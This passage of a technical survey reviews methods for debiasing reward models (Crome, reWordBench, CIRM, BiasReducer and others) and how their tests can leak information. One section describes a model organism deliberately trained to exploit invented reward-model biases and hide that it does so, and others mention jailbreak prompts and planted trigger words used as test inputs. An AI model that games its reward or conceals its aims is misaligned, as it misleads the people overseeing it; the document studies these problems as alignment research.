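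The researchers also varied the size of the bonus, which suggests what partial debiasing might achieve. When they cut it from 0.5 to 0.3 in the health run that rewarded particular words, the feature reached 20% of top-scoring answers at step 139 instead of step 93. In the format run on instructions, the feature reached 20% at step 171 with either bonus. Removing 40% of a bias may therefore only delay its exploitation, or make no difference.

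Policies that exploited the bonus also became worse at following instructions. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the original model scored 31.7 and a policy trained without a bonus scored 33.3. Policies that exploited bonuses for words, format and self-praise scored 27.3, 27.3 and 23.7. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. Evaluation by another language model can evidently miss the damage, perhaps because that model also favors the same feature.

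Wang, Hao and colleagues did not test a debiasing method, but their design would work well for testing one. Researchers could measure how much of the 0.5 points remains after debiasing and whether the policy still learns to exploit it during a long training run.

### Invented biases withheld from training

A policy might also exploit a bias that its training never rewarded. Marks and colleagues studied this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) with a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately give a problem to study it. Their model exploited supposed biases of reward models and hid that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

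The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 invented biases. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, for example, and penalise health advice that recommends seeing a doctor. The researchers then used DPO to teach the model to act on the biases. For each prompt, they sampled six answers and used a classifier to count how many of the applicable biases each answer exploited. This count served as the reward because no reward model with these biases existed. They then paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest.

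Like Marks and colleagues, they divided 51 of the biases into 46 for training and five for testing. They removed any training example in which a test bias applied or appeared. To measure exploitation, they wrote 100 prompts for each of the five test biases and each of five training biases. They chose questions where the biased behaviour would be obviously out of place, such as a request for a traditional Caesar dressing.

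DPO increased exploitation of both the training biases and the test biases. Sheshadri and colleagues chart the rates without stating the values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than how much of it carried over. Supervised fine-tuning on only the high-scoring answers increased exploitation of the training biases but reduced exploitation of the test biases to below its level before fine-tuning.

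They suggest the reduction may have happened because the classifier missed some examples where a test bias applied but the answer didn't exploit it. Supervised fine-tuning on those examples would have taught the model not to exploit those biases. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so examples where neither answer exploited the test bias would have had much less influence. In a debiasing experiment, the same filtering mistake could make a method look as if it had generalised to a held-out bias when it had trained on examples of that bias.

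The five test biases were also only partly held out, because the model had read about them in the synthetic documents but had not practiced exploiting them. In a stricter test, the prompt included a news article describing a new bias. The test measured whether the model followed the bias more often when the article attributed the preference to a reward model than to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. The Llama model showed only a small increase, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. For the original model organism, built on Anthropic's Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

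This comparison matters because a model might include chocolate only because chocolate was common in its training text. OpenAI describes a related design that controls for this by training two copies of a model on opposite claims. One copy is trained on text stating that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing Python loops, while EU law requires ordinary for-loops. The other is trained on the reverse. If the first copy used list comprehensions 60% of the time and the second 35%, the 25-point gap would measure how far the model favors graders' preferences over the law, regardless of its usual coding style.

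Success on the five test biases means that exploitation generalises, whereas a debiasing test measures whether the removal of biases generalises. The model organism learned to seek out features that reward models supposedly score highly, and this one aim could lead it to exploit every bias it has learned about. A debiased reward model has to stop rewarding features that may have entered its score for unrelated reasons, so training it to ignore length gives it no comparable reason to ignore flattery. The spread of exploitation from 46 biases to five others is therefore not evidence that removing the 46 would remove the other five. It does suggest that a single remaining bias could be more dangerous when the policy has already learned about it, since the policy would not have to discover it by chance.

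To study debiasing with the same list, researchers would need a reward model that actually had all 51 biases. They could then debias it on 46 of them and measure the other five. The published preference pairs could help train such a model, but researchers would have to write new pairs for the five test biases.

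## Methods that name no bias: Crome on rewritten inputs

InfoRM, WARM and RRM work without a list of biases, but all three still favoured the planted keyword. Crome, introduced by Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also needs no such list. It uses a language model to identify the features that should affect the score, then trains the reward model to respond to them. Much of the evidence for Crome comes from reWordBench, a benchmark that rewrites prompts and answers in ways that should not change which answer is better.

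### How Crome builds its training pairs

Srivastava and colleagues call a feature causal if it really determines quality, as accuracy does. They start from about 60,000 preference pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset. For each pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the prompt and both answers and lists five attributes that matter for judging them. It then rewrites both answers one attribute at a time, making the preferred answer worse on that attribute and the rejected answer better.

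In one example, the user asks for a table of two causes of global warming. Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as qualities of a good answer. To reduce accuracy, it replaces the statement that greenhouse gases trap heat with the claim that they "make the sky brighter". The original and the rewrite form a causal augmentation, with the original labelled as better. Both versions use a table and share much of their wording, so rewarding those features wouldn't help the reward model predict the label.

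Few rewrites are this clean. Making an answer less complete usually makes it shorter too, so the reward model could learn to reward length instead. A neutral augmentation deals with this by attaching the same two answers to an unrelated prompt, for instance a question about changing a bicycle tyre, and labelling them a tie. If the scores differ by Δ, the loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

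which is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they are two points apart. Neither answer helps with the tyre, so the label is a tie whether the answers differ in length, tone or something nobody has thought of. This is why Crome needs no list of spurious features. RRM's ties work on the same principle, but Crome's include the rewritten answers, so they can also counter the side effects of rewriting.

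Srivastava and colleagues filter the new pairs as RRM does. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

They also give a proof for an idealised case. With k causal attributes, ℓ spurious ones and m causal augmentations, the error in the learned reward is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{k}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(k+\ell)}{m}}$$

Going from a thousand spurious attributes to a million raises the second term by only about 41%, which suggests that a long list of unknown biases need not be a problem. However, the proof assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. Real rewrites often change both, which is why Crome has neutral augmentations.

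### Biases that enter through the list

Gemini's list reintroduces some familiar biases. To make the global warming answer less concise, Gemini adds repetition and the opening "Sure, I can definitely help you with that!" The resulting pair trains the reward model to penalize padding and a stock phrase much like the one in RRM's planted test. Having conciseness on the list effectively makes length a target bias, even though nobody chose it as one.

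The list can also strengthen a bias. Format is a reasonable attribute here, because the user asked for a table. On other prompts, listing format could train the reward model to favour attractive formatting even when it doesn't improve the answer. The same could happen with any other biasing feature that Gemini wrongly lists as a sign of quality.

The ties also have the same loophole as RRM, since they cover only off-topic answers. Srivastava and colleagues explain that a model that prefers bullet points would learn from the ties to reward bullet points only when the answer is relevant.

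### Results against RRM and an ordinary reward model

The table gives accuracy for three reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT. Each reads two answers together and picks the better one.

| Test | Ordinary (%) | RRM (%) | Crome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |
| RewardBench, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| – Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| – Chat Hard | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
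| – Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| – Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| reWordBench, average | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |

Crome's gains on RewardBench come mostly from the safety and reasoning categories. Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtle differences between the answers, is probably the closest of the four to a test of bias. Crome did not reliably beat RRM on Chat Hard, winning three and losing three of the six comparisons across three base models and two types of reward model.

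Crome leads RRM by 8.0 points on reWordBench, but it already leads by 5.3 points on the untransformed questions in RewardBench. Better resistance to rewriting can therefore explain only about 2.7 points of the reWordBench lead. This estimate is rough because the two averages weight the questions differently.

Some of Crome's advantage over RRM also depends on the model that writes the new answers. RRM only rearranges existing answers, while Crome adds text from Gemini. When Srivastava and colleagues used the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT instead, Crome's lead shrank to 2.6 points on RewardBench and 3.2 on reWordBench. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on a strong model's knowledge. That may be right, but Gemma-3-27B-IT is three times the size of the reward model trained on its answers.

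To separate the effects of the two kinds of augmentation, Srivastava and colleagues trained one version on causal pairs alone and others with various neutral pairs added. Every version with neutral pairs did better on average. Neutral pairs with unrelated prompts worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from neutral pairs in which a language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. These pairs are on-topic, so they avoid the loophole described above, which might explain their advantage. The researchers don't report a version with neutral pairs alone, so the ablations are better evidence of what the neutral pairs add than of what the causal pairs add.

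### More samples to choose from

For best-of-N, the researchers sampled N answers to each RewardBench prompt from Gemma-2-9B-IT and had GPT-4 compare the answers that each reward model selected. With four samples, Crome's choice beat RRM's in 28.0% of comparisons, lost in 14.1% and tied in the rest. With 32 samples, it won 45.5% and lost 22.0%. Excluding ties, Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons at every value of N. A larger N made the reward models disagree more often but did not increase Crome's advantage when they disagreed.

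A safety test gave a less flattering result. On harmful prompts from WildGuardTest, the share of attacks that succeeded rose with N for all three reward models:

| Samples | Ordinary (%) | RRM (%) | Crome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8 | 32.5 | 32.2 |
| 32 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 39.4 |

If a reward model judged safety well, the answers it selected should become safer as the number of samples grew, because it would have more chances to find a harmless one. With Crome, the selected answers still became more harmful, though more slowly, so its reward model still gives higher scores to some feature that correlates with harmful answers.

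### What reWordBench changes

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to the pairs in RewardBench and checked whether ten reward models still preferred the right answer. The table gives the results for one of these models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, with similar transformations grouped together.

| Transformation | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
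|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around each text | 91 | 92 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 | 91 |
| Random Twitter handle or link at the end | 92 | 89–90 |
| Empty phrases such as "and true is true" at the end | 92 | 85 |
| Preferred answer pasted into the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91 | 82–83 |
| Prompt in a letter-shift cipher | 91 | 60–66 |
| Paraphrase | 91 | 75 |
| Translation into Spanish and back | 90 | 75 |
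| Conversion to speech and back | 91 | 77 |
| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | 90 | 59 |
| Typing errors (five kinds) | 91 | 84–88 |
| One word deleted | 91 | 89 |
| Code compressed, with variables renamed | 93 | 91 |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93 | 93 |
| "# bad" in the right program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93 | 22 |
| The other program pasted after the end of each program | 93 | 15 |
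| Answer formats of two mathematics solutions swapped | 95 | 73 |
| Jailbreak prompts (four) | 91 | 87–95 |

Guessing would score 50%, so this model did far worse than chance on two of the code transformations. The misleading comments lowered all ten models' scores, by 35 to 86 points. Other effects depended heavily on the model. One of the two ciphers lowered the least affected model's score by 7 points and the most affected model's by 73.

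Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with 23 transformations because Wu and colleagues had not yet released it. Crome came out ahead on 21 of them. The individual scores appear only in a chart, without values, so it is hard to tell which transformations account for the gain.

### Training on paraphrases, testing on everything else

Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment that works as a held-out test in its own right. They trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores, then tested it on all the transformations. For an answer y with human score s and paraphrase ỹ, the loss is

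$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

with α set to 10. Suppose the human score is 3, and the model gives the answer 3.2 and the paraphrase 2.7. The loss is 0.04 + 2.5 = 2.54, nearly all of it from the inconsistency.

The table compares this paraphrase-trained model with a standard model trained on the human scores alone. Each cell gives the standard model's figure first. The last two columns show how many points of accuracy each model lost under paraphrase and under the other transformations.

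| Category | Original accuracy (%) | Transformed accuracy (%) | Loss, paraphrase | Loss, other transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 5.0 → 1.4 | 15.9 → 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 | 17.1 → 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 11.8 → 3.9 | 9.1 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 4.9 → 5.5 | 21.9 → 16.6 |

The drop in accuracy under the other transformations shrank in every category, which Wu and colleagues present as generalisation from paraphrases. But the drop can also shrink because accuracy on the original questions fell, which accounts for just over half of the improvement on Chat Hard. On Safety, the paraphrase-trained model was less accurate both before and after the transformations, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a lack of safety examples in the training data. The better evidence for transfer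 is that accuracy on the transformed questions rose by three to four points in every category except Safety.

Extra data alone does not explain the rise. When Wu and colleagues used the paraphrases as ordinary training examples with the same human scores, accuracy on the transformed inputs rose by less. On Chat Hard, for example, it rose from 54.1% to 54.6%.

Transfer still followed a strange pattern. On Chat Hard and Reasoning, training on paraphrases hardly changed the accuracy lost under paraphrase, but it clearly reduced the accuracy lost under transformations the model had never seen. Perhaps the consistency term makes the scores less sensitive to small changes in wording or spelling generally. Separate results for each transformation would help to test this, but Wu and colleagues give them for only one unseen transformation, pasting the preferred answer above the prompt. There, a larger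 α meant a smaller loss of accuracy. For the rest, the reported results don't show whether the gain came from translation into Spanish and back, which is close to paraphrasing, or from a very different transformation, such as the one involving code comments.

The paraphrase-trained model also chose better answers in best-of-64. Its choices won up to 59% of comparisons with the standard model's. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the comparisons and had also written the paraphrases, so it may share some preferences with the paraphrase-trained model.

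### A bias can survive every rewrite

These experiments mostly measure stability, and a reward model can have a perfectly stable preference for the wrong thing. Suppose its score is the quality of the answer plus w points for a confident tone:

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+w\,A(y)$$

A is 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a hesitant one. If a paraphrase keeps the tone, A stays the same and w drops out of the consistency term, so training for consistency does not reduce w. Wu and colleagues explicitly prompt for paraphrases in the same style, so training on them should leave biases like this one largely unchanged.

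Most of the test transformations can similarly miss a bias, because they change both answers in the same way and any bonus for the added feature cancels out. In the table's code comment tests, adding "# bad" to both programs left the Skywork model's accuracy at 93%, but its accuracy was 22% when the comments differed, which shows that it relies heavily on comments.

The misleading comments and the swapped answer formats are therefore the closest that reWordBench comes to testing new biases. In the original mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under a heading, so a reward model can do well by rewarding the box. Swapping the formats exposes models that do this. The pasted programs are a less clear case, because a model may fail on them simply by not recognising that code after a return statement never runs. JudgeBiasBench would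 class that as an error, not a bias.

Typing errors, ciphers and look-alike characters give neither answer an advantage. It is useful for a reward model to cope with them, but this is very little evidence that it resists flattery or false confidence. Srivastava and colleagues give examples of formatting and politeness bias but do not measure how much Crome reduces either. They acknowledge that whether Crome can handle entirely new kinds of spurious correlation is an open question. Counterfactual pairs for sycophancy would test this more directly, as would a search for unlisted biases after training.

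### DIR, REFORM and sparse autoencoders

Claims that three other methods generalize need similar care. Li and colleagues tested their information-based method, DIR, on length, sycophancy and format. These were all target biases, since DIR needs labels for each one. A small network is trained to predict the labels from the reward model's internal states, and the reward model is trained to make the prediction harder.

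DIR can remove more kinds of relationship than a correction based on linear correlation can. If a reward model prefers medium-length answers to both short and long ones, its scores might have no linear correlation with length, so the correlation-based correction would miss the bias. DIR could still detect it, but only after someone had named length as the problem.

REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, does not need a named attribute. It generates text with a policy trained to write preferred answers. At each step, it looks at the policy's most likely next words and chooses one that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. This should produce a good answer that the reward model underrates. With a policy trained on reversed preferences, REFORM does the opposite and produces bad answers that the reward model overrates. The researchers did this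 for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, kept the rewrites that the reward model scored wrongly, and added them to the training data for a new reward model.

They then tested it on verbosity, capitalisation, repetition and misspelling, none of which they had specified in training. Robustness improved on average, though it declined slightly for capitalisation, and accuracy on unaltered pairs fell by 0.6 and 1.7 points on the two datasets. This is closer to a held-out test than anything reported for DIR. But only verbosity resembles the biases discussed so far. The other three changes alter harmful words or phrases to test whether the reward model still recognises them.

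REFORM also has trouble with any bias already in the preference data. If annotators favoured long answers, a policy trained on their choices will write long answers, and the method will treat those as examples of good writing. It can find where the reward model departs from the annotators' preferences, but not where those preferences are biased.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to reward models that are already trained. This is a network that re-expresses a model's internal activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. The study covers three ways to reverse a reward model's preference: paraphrasing the most influential words, adding phrases that praise or warn against an answer, and planting a hidden trigger word during training. For a Skywork model on safety data, a learned correction restored the right preference in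 81.3% of pairs with added phrases but only 20.5% of paraphrased pairs.

In the main experiments, each detector was trained and tested on the same type of change. The study also reports good detection of unseen variants and tests the corrected models on a general benchmark, RewardBench 2. Neither evaluation tests whether a detector trained on paraphrases also works on added phrases.

The added phrases were also one-sided, like the cues in JudgeBiasBench's training data. The better answer always received the warning, and the worse one always received the reassurance that it was "helpful and safe". A correction that only learned to lower the scores of answers containing reassurance would therefore perform just as well.

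## How method choices leak information about the test biases: CIRM and BiasReducer

Information about a test bias can influence a debiasing method even if the method never trains on examples of that bias. If the designers try several versions and keep the one that does best on a flattery benchmark, the benchmark has shaped the method, even though the training data contained no flattering answers. This is selection leakage, in which information about the test biases reaches a method through the choice of settings, features or final version.

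Designers can leak information about the test biases into a method by tuning a setting, such as the strength of a length correction, on those biases. They may also decide which features to correct after seeing what a benchmark covers, or develop several versions and publish the one with the best test result. If the benchmark is public, even a team that tests only once can benefit from leakage, because it may build on ideas that earlier teams kept for doing well on the same benchmark.

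### The best of 20 equal settings

Suppose a team tries 20 settings that are equally good, and chance alone makes their measured scores vary with a standard deviation σ of 2 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of N settings will on average appear better than the mean by

$$m_N\,\sigma$$

where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. For 20 settings it is about 1.87, so the winner appears about 3.7 points better than average without being better at all. The figure would be 1.1 points for two settings, 2.3 for five and 5.0 for 100. The same arithmetic applies if 20 teams each test one idea and only the most successful team publishes.

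A standard deviation of 2 points is realistic because it is the sampling error for a reward model that gets 80% of 400 test pairs right, and most JudgeBiasBench test sets are about that size. However, versions of one method tested on the same pairs tend to make many of the same mistakes. If their errors correlate at 0.75, the spread between their scores halves, and so does the winner's apparent lead.

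Testing the chosen method on fresh examples of the same biases removes this inflation, because luck on the first examples does not carry over to new ones. The method can still score well because it really does fit those particular biases. For example, a strong length correction might work on any number of new padded answers and still do nothing about flattery.

Suppose the settings also differ in how well they suit the test biases, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points on top of the 2 points of noise. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5, and the best of 20 settings appears 4.7 points better than average. About 3.0 points of this lead are luck, which would disappear on fresh examples. The other 1.7 points are a real advantage on the test biases, but they would disappear on a new bias that calls for different settings. Even with enough test examples to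 eliminate the noise, the best setting would lead by 2.8 points, all of it specific to the biases in the benchmark.

### Earlier lessons from image models

Researchers encountered selection leakage several years ago in visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image. Many models learned to guess from the question alone, since the answer to "Is there a … in the image?" is usually yes. The VQA-CP benchmark exposes such guessing by making the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing.

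*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) found that almost all the methods evaluated on VQA-CP relied on knowing how its designers had built it. Almost all also used the test set to choose settings, because the benchmark had no official validation set. To show how much this knowledge could help, the researchers wrote a program that ignored the image and answered at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. It beat the published methods on yes/no questions, with 83.3% right, and on number questions, with 49.3% right, but it got almost none of the remaining questions right.

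They also tested a more ordinary correction, which penalised a model for giving the right answer when the question came with a random image. When they tuned its strength on the test set, accuracy there rose from 38.8% to 55.4%, above the best published result in their comparison. But accuracy on held-out questions that followed the training pattern fell from 64.7% to 54.2%. The field's usual check, retraining the model on a more balanced dataset, would have mostly missed this loss, because accuracy there fell by only 2.7 points.

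*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) later introduced test sets for nine shortcuts, such as answering "green" whenever the question mentions grass. One method that did well on VQA-CP improved its base model on only a few of the nine. This resembles testing a debiasing method on several bias families when its designers considered only one.

The choice of settings can also decide which method appears to work. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studied image classifiers that are trained on several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and then tested on a new one. The paper compared three ways of choosing among 20 random settings for each of nine algorithms. The table gives accuracy on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue to the label. IRM is an algorithm designed to ignore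 clues whose relation to the label changes between domains.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training (%) | IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain, withheld in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Examples from the test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM beat ordinary training by 11.7 points when its settings were chosen on the test domain, but showed no benefit when they were chosen on new examples from the training domains. Averaged across all seven datasets, no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of the three rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings.

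### CIRM: five style biases and a validation split

CIRM, the method in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, corrects a trained reward model for five style biases: length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt's wording, exclamation marks and bold text. For each bias, the researchers measured the feature in a set of answers and selected the k neurons whose activity correlated most positively with it and the k whose activity correlated most negatively. When the reward model scores a new answer, CIRM sets each of these neurons to its median activity. Each neuron then has the same value for every answer, so it can no longer add to the difference between two scores.

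The researchers considered seven values of k for each of the five biases and tried 100 of the 7⁵ = 16,807 possible combinations. They used 500 examples from RewardBench to find the neurons, calculate the medians and choose k. They then tested CIRM on the rest of RewardBench and on another benchmark, RM-Bench.

This split keeps lucky settings from inflating the results. The best of 100 combinations probably scores higher on the 500 examples used to choose it than it would on others. When the better answer was the shorter one, CIRM raised accuracy only from 77.93% to 78.02% for one reward model and from 89.34% to 89.42% for the other. Each gain is consistent with one more correct pair out of about 1,210. A simple length penalty raised the first model to 85.12%, though it lowered accuracy when the better answer was longer. CIRM sometimes helped more when the reward models were used to label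 training data for a policy. In the best case, a Llama policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9%.

The split doesn't prevent the method from being fitted to the five biases, because both parts of RewardBench test the same ones. It may not cover every design choice either. The researchers also tried setting the neurons to zero and copying one answer's activity into the other. They kept the medians because these did best "on benchmarks for RMs", but didn't say whether those benchmarks included the test examples. Any leak is probably small, since the best of three equally good versions appears only about 0.85 standard deviations better than average, but the method's gains are also small.

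An appendix suggests that CIRM can also reduce unknown biases, although the paper's limitations section describes generalisation beyond the five biases as unclear. After training with CIRM's labels, a policy made less use of lists, which are not among the five features. The evidence is one example, an answer to "Who is Larry Page?" that had six list items with CIRM and nine without it. Lists often appear with bold text and paragraph breaks, so even if the result held in a larger sample, it would only show transfer to a bias related to ones the method had already seen.

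The researchers ran part of a better test. They removed one of the five corrections at a time, relabelled the data and trained a new policy, but they evaluated these policies only on general benchmarks. One benchmark also records answer length, which allows a rough check. The policy's answers averaged 2,368 characters with no correction, 2,345 with all five and 2,370 with every correction except the one for length. The transfer ratio is −2/23, or about −0.09, so there is no sign that the other four corrections reduced length bias. However, an effect of 23 characters is too small to support a firm conclusion. Measuring each omitted bias directly in the reward model would be more informative and would require no further training.

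### BiasReducer: separate tuning data and a fixed list

BiasReducer, published in September 2026, separates tuning from testing more thoroughly. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, who are a different team from the designers of RRM, start with seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. They edit only the reward model's last layer, a list of weights w that turns its internal state into a score. For each attribute, they estimate a direction C along which the internal state changes as the attribute increases. They then adjust the weights:

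$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C$$

It follows that w′ · C = (1 − λ)(w · C). Setting λ to 1 removes the linear link between the score and the measured attribute in the tuning data. Setting λ to 0.5 halves the link, and setting λ to 1.5 reverses the link at half its original strength.

The researchers chose λ on a separate preference dataset, after removing examples that shared a prompt or a sequence of 13 words with the test benchmarks. For each attribute, they took the value that changed the scores most without lowering accuracy on validation pairs by more than 2 points. These values were the starting point for every new dataset.

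BiasReducer then selects corrections for a new dataset. It ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each correction would change the scores. This requires the dataset's answers but not its preference labels. The full version combines up to four corrections and weakens them if together they lower accuracy too much on the validation pairs. The table gives average accuracy for five reward models, including versions the researchers fine-tuned with RRM's augmentation.

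| Benchmark | Original (%) | RRM (%) | BiasReducer (%) | BiasReducer's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5 | 56.7 | 60.8 | 8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 50.8 | 18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.9 | 6.9 |

There is good evidence that the researchers did not tune the correction strengths on these benchmarks. For one reward model, the strength chosen on separate data gained 9.2 points on RM-Bench-Hard, while a single correction with λ fixed at 1 would have gained 22.8, so anyone tuning on that benchmark would have chosen the single correction.

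Leakage through the rest of the design is harder to rule out. Liu, Miao and colleagues compared several design choices on the test benchmarks, including how many dimensions of the attribute encoder could be active at once. Their default number beat both alternatives on all three benchmarks, with a gain of 18.0 points on Arena-StyleConflict against 7.4 and 10.6. They present this as a sensitivity check and don't say whether they had fixed the default beforehand. Other defaults were not the best. For example, allowing six corrections instead of the default four did slightly better on two of the benchmarks.

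The fixed list of attributes is a more important limit on what the results show. In RM-Bench-Hard, the better answer always has the plainer style. Liu, Miao and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict themselves from 1,000 pairs in which the answer people rejected was at least 1.3 times as long as the one they preferred and had at least as much formatting. Both benchmarks mainly test length and formatting, which are on the list.

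Arena-StyleConflict is also one-sided. Always choosing the shorter answer would score 100%, so the benchmark rewards overcorrection. On this benchmark, BiasReducer applied a length correction with λ = 1.5 to one reward model, which was enough to turn its preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones. The main safeguard against overcorrection is the limit on how much accuracy can drop on the tuning data.

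JudgeBiasBench comes closer to a test on new biases. The researchers used its seven superficial-quality test sets, four of which match attributes on the list: length, formatting, assertiveness and sycophancy. The other three, authority, sentiment and concreteness, have no attribute of the same name and contain 1,139 of the 2,380 pairs. The paper reports only an average gain of 6.9 points over all seven sets. If BiasReducer had no effect on the three unlisted biases, an average gain of 13.2 points on the other four sets would still produce that result. Separate results for each set would show whether the method helped with the unlisted biases, although authority and concreteness may belong to the same family as confidence.

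Liu, Miao and colleagues did not use the gender and race pairs in JudgeBiasBench, which would have provided a new family of biases without extra data collection. These pairs would also have helped expose overcorrection, because the added text is in the better answer.

BiasReducer also had an advantage on JudgeBiasBench that it might lack in practice. It chose corrections separately for each of the seven test sets, so the length pairs formed one batch and the sycophancy pairs another, whereas real answers mix these biases. The researchers also tested it on the same answers it had used to choose its corrections. This second advantage would be easy to remove, since a random sample of 100 pairs from each set led to the same top-ranked correction in 89% of trials.

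The experiments therefore support the claim that BiasReducer can pick useful corrections from its list for an unlabelled dataset, but they do not test whether it helps against a bias missing from the list. Deleting one attribute, relearning the encoder without it and measuring the corresponding bias would test this without retraining the reward model. RRM is a useful comparison because it has no list, and it beat BiasReducer on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five reward models, by 1.6 and 3.7 points.

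### Policies trained on the edited reward model

Liu, Miao and colleagues also used the GRPO algorithm to train two policies, one with the original Mistral-7B reward model and one with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the policies' answers to 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Too verbose (%) | Sycophantic (%) | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53 | 6 | 274 |
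| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74 | 8 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58 | 4 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66 | 6 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70 | 11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55 | 3 | 291 |

The edited reward model led to less verbose answers from both policies, with no real loss of quality. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker because the differences come from a handful of answers (8 against 4 for Qwen and 11 against 3 for Llama). Mistral-7B was also the reward model with the largest average benchmark gain, so other reward models may benefit less.

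Best-of-256 selection gave similar results. The edited reward model reduced the share of overly verbose answers from 65% to 59% for Qwen and from 74% to 62% for Llama, while quality hardly changed.

Verbosity and sycophancy are both on BiasReducer's list, so these experiments tested biases the method targets. The judge's instructions also covered unsupported confidence, but the paper reports no results for it. Confidence is on the list too, so such results would not have shown what happens to a feature the method doesn't target.

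### A cleaner procedure

The leave-one-bias-out rotation described earlier keeps the withheld bias family out of the choice of settings, but researchers still need a way to choose them. Nested selection adds a second rotation inside the first. Suppose there are six families and 20 candidate settings. Before testing on the sixth family, the researchers withhold each of the other five in turn, train a model with each setting on the remaining four, and measure it on the one they left out. They choose the setting with the best results, use it to train a model on all five families, and test that model once on the sixth.

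In a full rotation, a model trained without families A and B can help choose the settings for both the test on A and the test on B. There are 15 ways to withhold two families out of six, so trying 20 settings requires 300 runs, plus six for the final models. This would take a lot of computation for a method that retrains the reward model, but much less for methods like CIRM and BiasReducer, which edit a finished model.

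Before the final test, the researchers should write down the features they will correct, the candidate settings, the measure and the rule for choosing between settings. They should include the rule because they can also tailor it to the data they used to develop it. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, developed such a rule for image classifiers using two datasets, with the test results for all 64 candidate settings visible. The rule took the 16 settings that did best on ordinary validation data, then picked the one with the highest and steadiest accuracy on withheld training domains. Zaveri then fixed the rule and tried it on two new datasets. It beat ordinary validation by an average of only 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.0, and did worse on nine of the 14 test domains.

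Comparison methods need as much tuning as the proposed method. A team that tries 20 settings for its own method and one for the baseline could find a 3.7-point advantage even when the two are equally good. Reports should also give the number of settings tried and versions abandoned, and the average result as well as the best, so that readers can judge how much of a lead might be luck. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire search three times with new random settings, so their error bars include the variation due to the search.

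Finally, as with planted cues, people outside the team should choose the last test family after the method is final. A public benchmark cannot serve this purpose for long.

### Whether settings can be chosen without the target

One objection to this procedure is that nobody can choose good settings without some information about the target. *Moment Alignment* (2025) argues that selecting on the test domain is more realistic, since practitioners will probably check a model on at least a little target-domain data before deploying it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that selecting this way improved accuracy by about 2 points on average, although they did not consider it a valid way to run a benchmark.

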